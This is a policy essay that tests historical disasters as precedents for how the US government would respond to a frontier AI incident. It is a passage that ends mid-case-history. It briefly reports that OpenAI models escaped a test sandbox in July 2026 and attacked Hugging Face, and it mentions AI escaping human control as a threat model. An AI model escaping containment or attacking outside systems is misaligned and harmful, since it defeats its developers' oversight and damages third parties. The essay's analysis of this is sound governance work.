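# Where Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon mislead as precedents for a frontier AI incident

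## The three disasters and the forecast drawn from them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few private companies develop it. No US federal body yet has standing legal authority over it like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over airliners, and many people expect this to change only after something goes badly wrong. They usually argue from precedent, using past cases to predict or justify what should happen in a new one. They cite three American cases: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010. After each of them, the government or the industry built new institutions or rebuilt old ones.

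### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped working in Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and about half of it melted.

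The Three Mile Island accident did almost no physical harm to people. The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths on average, which it explained as about a 50 percent chance of no deaths, a 35 percent chance of one and a 12 percent chance of two. Since about 325,000 people in the same area would eventually die of cancer for other reasons, no statistical method could ever identify the extra cases. The harms the commission did find were severe but short-lived mental stress and costs of $1 billion to $2 billion.

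The NRC was already four years old at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, although people often write that the accident created it. Before the NRC, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics in the 1960s charged that its rules were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's *History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that two separate agencies should do these jobs. President Gerald Ford signed the law that split them on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025), and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The Kemeny Commission's instructions included evaluating how the NRC had licensed and inspected the plant. The United States therefore got its domain regulator for nuclear power (a public body with standing legal authority and expert staff for one technology or industry) through years of political argument before the accident.

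The accident led to an inquiry, some changes inside the NRC and a new industry body. *Executive Order 12130* (Carter, 1979) set up the inquiry two weeks after the meltdown. Its members concluded on 30 October that the NRC needed fundamental changes in its organisation, its procedures and above all its attitudes. They could only make recommendations, and they took no position on whether the country, which had 72 reactors in operation, should keep building them. Carter responded on 7 December. On 18 March 1980 he created a temporary Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee, and nine days later he sent Congress a plan that, according to the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), clarified the chairman's duties as the agency's principal executive.

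The electricity companies began setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the presidential commission on the accident, the Kemeny commission, had reported. INPO is an industry self-regulator, a body that companies fund and run to inspect and discipline one another. William Lee, who chaired its board, dated the idea to April and May 1979 in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), the transcript of a meeting between INPO's leaders and the commissioners. A record by Mattson (1979), who directed the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident, lists the agency staff and industry people who met on 17 August to discuss setting it up. When the Kemeny report came out, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, by the utility executive John Selby, already described INPO's steering committee, its purposes and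 an eventual staff of about 200. By March 1980 INPO had a budget of $11 million and 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon; the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. The airlines and several government agencies had shared responsibility for preventing such attacks. The FAA wrote the security rules for air travel, but the airlines had to screen passengers and mostly hired contractors to do it. The CIA, the FBI and other agencies gathered intelligence on terrorism. The Director of Central Intelligence nominally led the intelligence agencies but had limited power over most of them.

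Three new security institutions followed, at intervals of a year or more. On 19 November 2001 President George W. Bush signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening. On 25 November 2002 he signed the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which combined 22 agencies and offices, including the TSA. The DHS opened in January 2003 and absorbed most of its parts that March. The third law, signed on 17 December 2004 after a commission of inquiry had reported that July, created the post of Director of National Intelligence, whose holder oversees all the intelligence agencies. The FAA lost its security work but went on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots as before, which weakens 9/11 as an example of the state taking control of a technology.

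### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas surged up an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days. The government estimated the total at about 4.9 million barrels; a federal judge later found that 3.19 million had reached the Gulf.

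The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a branch of the Department of the Interior, policed offshore drilling while also leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting the royalties. Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, ordered its break-up on 19 May 2010, while the well was still flowing. A new office took over the revenue work on 1 October 2010, but the break-up wasn't complete until exactly a year later, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. By then, the government had imposed and lifted a moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a presidential commission had published its report.

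The table counts days from each disaster to the main steps that followed it.

| Disaster | Deaths | Step | Date of step | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | None | Carter creates the Kemeny Commission | 11 April 1979 | 14 |
| | | Kemeny Commission reports | 30 October 1979 | 216 |
| | | INPO, with 36 staff, presents itself to the NRC | 11 March 1980 | 349 |
| | | Carter sends Congress his plan for the NRC | 27 March 1980 | 365 |
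| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | Bush signs the law creating the TSA | 19 November 2001 | 69 |
| | | Bush signs the law creating DHS | 25 November 2002 | 440 |
| | | DHS opens | 24 January 2003 | 500 |
| | | Bush signs the law creating the Director of National Intelligence | 17 December 2004 | 1,193 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | 11 | Salazar orders the break-up of the MMS | 19 May 2010 | 29 |
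| | | Presidential commission reports | 11 January 2011 | 266 |
| | | The leasing and safety bureaus open | 1 October 2011 | 529 |

A forecaster can draw very different estimates of the speed of government response from these dates. The break-up of the MMS took 29 days if one counts to the order, or 529 if one counts to the day the last successors began operating. The death toll is also a poor guide to speed. Three Mile Island killed nobody and had a presidential inquiry within two weeks, whereas Bush signed the law creating the 9/11 Commission more than a year after the attacks.

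### The forecast

The forecast is that a serious AI incident will lead, within months or a few years, to a new or rebuilt institution that takes control of frontier AI.

The forecast can be proved wrong only if "takes control" has a fairly strict meaning, since almost any serious incident would lead to hearings and a commission of inquiry. A reasonable test is whether someone can, by law or in practice, inspect a frontier developer, make it change its conduct, and stop it from training or releasing a model. The Kemeny Commission would have failed the equivalent test for reactors, and the NRC would have passed it even before the accident.

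The forecast also leaves open who ends up with the control. There are five candidates:

- An existing agency with stronger powers, as with the NRC after 1979. For AI this might be the Department of Commerce, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests models, or the Federal Trade Commission.
- A new agency, as with the TSA.
- The security services, meaning the intelligence agencies, the military or a department like DHS. This becomes more likely if people see the incident as an attack.
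- An industry body on the pattern of INPO.
- Nobody new. The companies carry on under the courts, the general law and their own promises.

More than one of these outcomes can occur at once, as in the nuclear case, and the same incident may lead to different outcomes in different countries. But the forecast is wrong if the last outcome occurs, and it is nearly useless for planning if it doesn't distinguish between the other four.

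### How writers use the precedents

Two opinion pieces, one written before the AI incidents of 2026 and one after, start from the same industry but reach different conclusions.

The earlier one is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It argues that a large AI disaster would turn the public against the technology, as happened with nuclear power, bring on a wave of restrictive regulation and let China overtake the United States. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power; by 1984, after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that after the much deadlier Chernobyl accident of 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, countries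 were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. To avoid a similar backlash against AI, CNAS recommends light oversight now. In the full text, which Just Security published, it asks the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree with industry in advance on who does what in a crisis.

The 72 percent figure is an association, and there is good reason not to attribute it to the accident alone. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a catalogue of events that changed the politics of a technology, notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned American plants by 1979 and that the accident reinforced a tightening of safety rules that had already begun. Someone who attributes the whole decline to Three Mile Island will overestimate the effect of an AI incident that happens while the industry is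 still growing fast.

In the later piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, 24 October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel that they have to follow, and a single disaster could discredit them all. He regards government regulation as essential, but asks more immediately whether the companies can act by themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as the blueprint. William Lee had described the same dependence to the NRC in 1980, when he told the commissioners that the utilities now understood how much they relied on one another for safety.

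I would be cautious about the word "blueprint" if it suggests that the nuclear industry managed alone.

INPO developed alongside a federal regulator that could already shut a plant down, and E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes INPO's work as a supplement to the government's. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear startups are now balking at joining.

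CNAS derives a public revolt and heavy-handed rules from Three Mile Island, while Bhardwaj derives a club of companies that keep each other in line. Both happened after the 1979 accident, so the precedent can support either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a still weaker claim. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* reports his warning at a summit in India that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl may force governments to regulate AI. This implies that a disaster is necessary for regulation, but not that it would be enough.

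### What counts as a frontier AI incident

A frontier AI incident is an event in which a frontier AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, accident or action its developer did not authorise. Writers on AI risk often use the term "warning shot" instead, but the definition AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe, and none of the three American disasters was one.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a water utility. The natural comparison is 9/11, when hijackers used working airliners as weapons. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system fails at its job. Bhardwaj's example of a mass misdiagnosis in a health system is an accident, as were Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon. Unauthorised action means that the system itself takes a harmful course that neither its developer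 nor its user asked for, as when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reactors and oil rigs do not do this, and none of the three disasters is a close parallel.

The type of incident probably affects who ends up in charge, since an attack invites the security services in and an accident invites a safety regulator. Four differences between AI and the older cases cut across all three types:

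- Frontier AI has no established domain regulator in the United States, so after an incident there may be no agency to strengthen or break up.
- A few private companies develop it, whereas Selby counted 60 companies that had named coordinators for the nuclear industry's technical response in 1979.
- It is global and dual-use (usable for both civilian benefit and military or criminal harm), so a government that halts it at home leaves rivals abroad free to continue and may give up something its own military wants.
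- Its harms may be hard to trace, because attribution means establishing which system did the harm, why it did so and who is legally responsible, and an AI system may leave no wrecked reactor or burning rig at which to start looking.

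## The argument from precedent and how a difference can weaken it

Anyone who expects an AI incident to produce a new authority because earlier disasters did is relying on an argument of this form:

1. A past disaster had certain features, F.
2. Those features led, through some mechanism, to an institution, I.
3. A frontier AI incident would also have F.
4. So a frontier AI incident will probably lead to something like I.

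The shock of 9/11 and the obvious failure of passenger screening by private contractors, for example, persuaded Congress to give the job to a federal agency, the TSA. A terrorist who used an AI model to attack a power grid would also cause a shock, and would have got past a private company's safeguards. So one might expect Congress to hand those safeguards to a federal agency too.

The likeness is real, but it supports the argument only if the proposed mechanism is right and would work again. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that breaks a causal step the argument depends on. Reactors and AI models differ in many ways, most of which don't matter to the argument. We can test a difference by identifying the step it might break and asking whether that step could still happen.

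Salazar could order the break-up of the MMS soon after the Deepwater Horizon blowout because the agency was part of his own department. No cabinet secretary has an equivalent agency for AI, which weakens the case for expecting a quick reorganisation by order after an AI incident. Oil is also a physical substance, whereas an AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. This difference is at least as striking, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because Salazar's authority over the MMS didn't depend on oil being physical.

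The ease of copying a model matters a great deal to other arguments. It is a serious problem for any that use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the precedent, because the agency's inspectors check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and people can't copy uranium. A difference may also rule out one way of creating an institution but not another. Without an existing AI regulator, the government can't reorganise one, as Salazar did, but Congress could still legislate. It created the TSA by law, and quickly, without having a similar agency to reorganise.

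One difference can greatly weaken a precedent because the outcome usually depends on several steps in a row. Suppose that a new institution appears only if people notice the disaster, they blame the industry, someone has a proposal ready, and an official has the power to adopt it. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If the chance that an official has the power drops to 20 percent, the total falls to about 10 percent, even though AI still matches the old case on everything else. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a long list of similarities can be poor evidence.

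### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who would use historical comparisons whatever scholars advised. They recommend that officials first write down what they know, what they don't know and what they are assuming about the present situation. Only then do officials turn to the comparisons that people in the room are making. According to the summary in *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), they list the likenesses and differences for each comparison and then work out what each one implies.

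The assumptions are easy to miss when a comparison comes to mind quickly. When President Truman was deciding whether to defend South Korea in 1950, he recalled Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, according to The Good Men Project. It also describes the book's warning about the "seductive influence" of an analogy.

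Neustadt and May also discuss a case in which the precedent misled people. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and began a mass vaccination campaign. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) recounts that the pandemic didn't come. At a meeting before the decision, an expert named Russell Alexander had asked what information might change the group's mind, such as when or where outbreaks happened. He never got an answer. Neustadt and May thought this was the right question because it makes people state the cause and effect they believe past experience has established. Answering it would have exposed how little data connected the new virus to the 1918 pandemic.

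Alexander's question is a good one to ask people who forecast the response to an AI incident. They don't know what the incident will be, and they often assume the public will blame the developer, when it might blame a foreign government, a hospital that used the system carelessly, or nobody in particular. If the public blamed a foreign government, the forecast would be very different, because officials might respond by buying more AI for defence.

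### How a disaster leads to an institution

To check the mechanism, a forecaster needs some theory of how governments come to act. A widely used one comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. He built on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972). On that model, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon's book of 1984 describes three streams:

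- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream contains the public mood, election results and the balance of power in government.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's term, are the people who promote a proposal and try to connect it to a problem while the window is open.

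A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Kingdon called it a focusing event, a term he also used for a symbol that suddenly catches on and for a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term to a sudden, rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. All three American disasters fit this definition, but slow harms from AI, such as gradual job loss, don't. A virus designed with AI might not fit either, if doctors mistook it for a natural one and investigators discovered AI's role a year later.

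Birkland's evidence is stronger on attention than on institutions. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) concluded from natural disasters and industrial accidents that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field. Interest groups may mobilise, and they often try to widen or contain the debate, but these effects fall short of creating a new agency.

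Birkland later became more cautious. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he labelled a work in progress, he wrote that an event does not guarantee change. He also criticised his earlier account as too mechanical. He had assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer and so narrows the choice of remedies. He now argued that it first produces many explanations and proposals, most of which get nowhere.

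His examples include 9/11, which gave people an occasion to gather existing ideas into one package. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Aviation security specialists had already discussed most of the measures that came up after the attacks, and they already knew of the tactic of rushing the cockpit.

The outcome also depended on what lawmakers could do. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. It had little power over how local schools were run, the Constitution limited what it could do about entertainment, and the gun lobby blocked stricter gun laws.

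These cases show a gap in the four-step argument, in which the features of the disaster alone determine the institution. If Kingdon and Birkland are right, the institution also depends on which proposals were ready and who had the power to adopt them, so two identical disasters ten years apart could lead to different institutions. For AI, then, studying the bills and plans already drafted may be more useful than working out how closely an incident would resemble 9/11.

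People who want nothing to change have an advantage, because they can wait for attention to fade, while their opponents have to get a law passed before it does. In his work on agendas, Birkland looks for an event's effects in the two years after it, which suggests one possible answer to Alexander's question. The forecast looks wrong if, two years after a serious incident that everyone attributes to frontier AI, nobody has gained the power to stop a developer from releasing a model. Even two years may be too early to judge, since the law creating the Director of National Intelligence came more than three years after 9/11. Birkland also suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent, so a series of small AI incidents could make a larger one less shocking.

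### Three Mile Island as a single case

Some people use Three Mile Island on its own to predict how the American public would react to an AI incident. Opinion did change immediately after that accident. Support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent to about 45 percent, and opposition rose from about 30 percent to about 45 percent. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again, partly because a public report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage.

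Three Mile Island attracted much more attention than earlier American reactor accidents, some of which were fatal, so the size of the harm doesn't explain the attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and the company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. There was little other news that week, and the accident took up 40 percent of television evening news coverage. A spokesman for the plant's owner said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the NRC said one was possible. The public already distrusted the industry, and the contradictions made people suspect a cover-up.

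An AI incident would probably also meet with distrust, since many Americans are already suspicious of large technology companies. It would take luck for it to also coincide with a similar film and a quiet news week. A single case can't show which of these conditions was necessary, so anyone who picks out distrust as the cause and predicts a similar reaction to AI is mostly relying on what they already believed.

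Public alarm isn't sufficient either. France and Germany had similar levels of public support for nuclear power, but the German movement against it gained a major ally in the new Green Party and largely succeeded in stopping new construction. The French movement had no party's support and failed. In Kingdon's terms, the two countries differed in the politics stream, which opinion polls alone would not have shown.

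### Uses of an analogy that don't need close similarity

Some scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology are aware of these problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison, and cites some whose authors point out that nuclear history is a sample of one and can't be rerun to see what would otherwise have happened. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the web, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing treaties and laws to AI.

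The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These works look at the first attempts to control the atom, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the authors adapt ideas such as deterrence and non-proliferation to competition between states over AI.
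- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This group draws on nuclear power and other dangerous industries for ideas about inspection, liability and the reporting of incidents.

Only the works on domestic safety regulation deal with the kind of institution that followed Three Mile Island. Hatz describes this group as relatively new and quite optimistic. Several of its authors want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit AI developers or respond to incidents, and the group as a whole studies the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints. These works argue for building such a body, but they aren't evidence that governments will build one. Hatz included only works that made recommendations, so her review can't serve as a survey of forecasts.

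The works concede large differences between AI and nuclear technology. The table applies the relevance test to four of these differences, and each defeats some arguments but not others.

| Difference that authors concede | An argument it breaks or weakens | An argument it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is software and hard to monitor | Inspectors could verify a treaty on AI as the IAEA verifies stocks of nuclear material | A president could appoint an inquiry, as Carter did in 1979 |
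| Private companies lead development | Governments will control AI from the start, as they did the atomic bomb | A regulator could license private operators, as the NRC licenses utilities |
| Progress is unusually fast | Officials could rely on detailed technical rules that take years to write | An official with the legal power could order a temporary halt |
| The world doesn't agree on the danger | Governments will soon accept a common authority | One country could pass a law after an attack on its own soil |

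Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because many of its uses don't require close similarity. Nuclear history can supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory in which states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage their projects. It can also provide warnings. The United States could repeat with AI the mistake it made with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The bold proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally bold ones now. Differences can even be a source of warnings, since they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

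This is a good defence of the scholars, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. A concept can be worth borrowing even if the events that inspired it never recur, whereas a forecaster who expects an INPO or a TSA for AI is claiming that the process that produced the original will work again. That claim requires the two cases to be similar at each step of the process. Warnings help a little more, since a good reason to think an AI version of the IAEA would fail is also a weak reason to expect governments not to build one. It is weak because governments often build institutions that don't work very well.

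Analogies can still affect the outcome by giving policymakers ideas. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. If enough officials associate AI with the IAEA, someone will have a plan modelled on it ready when there is an opportunity to act, even if the comparison is poor. A forecaster should therefore track which precedents are popular with people in power as well as which are accurate. Röhrlich thinks that history offers lessons but no blueprints. She writes that governments put in place the nuclear controls they could agree on, which weren't necessarily the most reliable.

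### Disasters that nobody survives

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone think the three disasters belong to the wrong reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate a base rate. Nearly everyone in the country survived each disaster and could hold hearings and pass laws afterwards, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody to do so. Politicians could wait for a reactor to melt down before they tightened the rules, because their own lives weren't at stake. Once they realise that AI is different, the argument goes, they will treat it like a possible war with a rival power and act before anything happens. People who make this argument prefer the precedent of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

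Governments did act early on nuclear weapons, but by building them. Serious discussion of international control began only in 1944, the Baruch Plan failed, and the IAEA was not set up until more than a decade after the war. Leaders who came to see AI as a matter of survival might also take control of it to develop it faster than their rivals. This suggests that, among the candidates for control, the security services are the most likely to take over, and they wouldn't need an incident to do so.

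The forecast is about what happens after an incident that leaves a government standing, so the objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does show that the forecast can't be a safety plan. All past disasters left someone to record them, so we can't use them to estimate how often the first serious accident with a technology would also be the last.

Defenders of the old precedents can reply that smaller AI incidents may come before a large one. Aviation became safer largely because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its practices before the next one. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't kill anyone, and engineers and officials could learn from what they did. If small incidents do come first, Three Mile Island is a reasonable comparison.

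People often find a near miss reassuring. It is evidence that a disaster could have happened and also that it didn't. Some people conclude from the false alarms of the Cold War that nuclear deterrence is fragile, while others conclude that it works, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. With AI, an early failure may look clumsy or even funny, and the developer will usually fix that particular fault, so the next failure seems like a familiar kind of bug.

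Birkland found that supporters of nuclear power treated Three Mile Island itself this way, describing the accident as a success for "defence in depth", the practice of building in several layers of protection. The industry was also more willing to talk to Congress about it than the oil industry was to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, which had covered Alaskan wildlife in oil. The reassuring interpretation didn't prevail, but it faced a presidential commission that disagreed and a movement that had opposed nuclear power for years.

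## Case histories on regulators that existed before the disaster

When the three American disasters happened, a federal agency already oversaw safety or security in each industry. Each agency had staff who knew the industry, legal powers over it and records of earlier failures, and it could take some of the blame. Reformers mostly moved existing powers from one office to another, which is much easier than creating new ones.

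### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC could act on Three Mile Island without waiting for Congress. Harold Denton, who ran its reactor-licensing office, went to the plant on 30 March 1979 as President Carter's representative and became the main source of reliable technical information. That spring the agency ordered the owners of similar reactors to make changes.

The NRC's files also helped the Kemeny Commission's inquiry. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and survived. Because the industry already had to report incidents to a regulator, the commission could trace how the manufacturer and the NRC had both looked into this event without the lesson reaching the operators at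 Three Mile Island.

The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but replaced their chairman. His reorganisation plan, which took effect on 1 October 1980, gave the chairman the commissioners' full powers during an emergency at a plant and made the agency's senior manager report to him. The commissioners as a group kept control of policy, rules and licences. The plan gave the NRC no new power over the utilities. The NRC could already fine them, and Congress separately raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

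### Airport screening

The FAA had required airlines to search passengers since 1973. The airlines' contractors paid screeners badly, and federal auditors found that screener turnover at the largest airports averaged more than 100 percent a year. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to certify the screening companies. The agency still hadn't brought the rule into force by September 2001, so after the attacks Congress had a documented failure and could blame an agency and several companies for it.

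Lawmakers agreed quickly that the government should take charge of screening, but they disagreed about who should employ the screeners. The Senate voted 100–0 for federal employees, while the House preferred contractors under federal supervision. The final law gave the government a year to replace the contractors, except at five airports that would test private screening. The new TSA also took over the FAA's security rules and security staff.

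After 9/11, Congress mainly changed who searched airline passengers. The government had already had the power to require searches for almost 30 years, and the checkpoints and procedures existed. "Rearrangement" still describes this reform less well than the other two, because the TSA hired tens of thousands of people. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to put federal employees in charge of a developer's safeguards, but the people who understand those safeguards mostly work for the developer.

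### The Minerals Management Service

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was vulnerable to it because its leases and royalties brought the government billions of dollars a year, and strict safety inspections could slow the drilling that produced that money.

Some MMS staff were also too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees of a royalty office near Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with company employees. Another report, released a month after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Most of the conduct in Louisiana was several years old,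 and nobody showed that it had caused the blowout. The presidential commission on the spill put more weight on the pressure for revenue and on the agency's shortage of money and expertise, but the scandals made the agency very hard to defend.

Salazar could divide the MMS by order because an earlier Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, had created it by order in 1982. The offshore drilling law gave its powers to the Secretary, who had delegated them to the MMS and could reassign them. The House passed a bill in July 2010 to write a division into law, but the Senate did not pass it.

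In 2009 the agency had also published a draft rule, over the industry's objections, that would require offshore companies to run formal safety-management systems. The Interior Department issued the final version in October 2010 and might have had no draft to finish if there had been no regulator before the disaster.

### Steamboats

No regulatory agency protected steamboat passengers in the 1830s. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes three attempts by Congress to make them safer. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing in Cincinnati. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. The first Steamboat Act became law 73 days later, on 7 July.

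The Act of 1838 required steamboat owners to get a licence from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The inspector had to make sure the hull was sound and the boilers were safe, but the Act didn't define "sound" or "safe". It also required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying a number. Judges knew little about boilers, and most people who understood them were disqualified as inspectors because they had a financial interest in building steamboats. Standards varied between districts.

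On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was racing another boat on the Hudson River, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least 70 people died when the *Henry Clay* was wrecked. A court later acquitted its surviving officers of manslaughter. Under the Act of 1838, manslaughter included carrying passengers without a licence, so the boat was probably licensed and an inspector had probably accepted two lifeboats as enough.

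Congress passed a stricter Act 33 days after the wreck. It prescribed pressure tests and materials for boilers and required pilots and engineers to hold licences, but still left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, killing an estimated 1,700 or more. Almost six years later, in February 1871, Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, which wrote the rules, examined crews and investigated accidents.

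Congress passed the first two Acts quickly partly because it was already considering steamboat legislation. President Martin Van Buren had asked for it in December 1837, before the *Moselle* exploded, and the bill that became the Act of 1852 was already before the Senate when the *Henry Clay* was lost. Although Congress could pass a law within weeks of a disaster, it did not create an agency that could apply one consistently until almost 33 years after the first Act.

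### Elixir Sulfanilamide

American drug regulation is a popular precedent for AI, and many people explain it as a response to tragedy. In this account, a shocking event stirs public opinion and politicians respond with a law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), who study the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that this account is an alternative to capture theory, in which regulation serves the industry it covers.

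The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of the 1930s was weak. It could act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs already on sale, but makers didn't have to show that a new drug was safe. Its officials knew from experience where the law failed. According to Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, they supplied most of the ideas for a new law, which a small group began drafting in March 1933. Cavers, a law professor, was in the group and admitted that he was a biased judge. The FDA couldn't legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it assembled dangerous and useless products into an exhibition that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors".

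Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933. Drug makers resisted it, as did publishers who feared losing advertising and apple growers who disliked the limits on insecticide residues. Another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, also opposed the bill because it wanted to keep its authority over false advertising. The House majority leader complained that nobody had lobbied Congress harder on any bill in 23 years. In 1936 the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill failed.

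In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the death toll at 105. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed. It had the legal power to do this only because the company had called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

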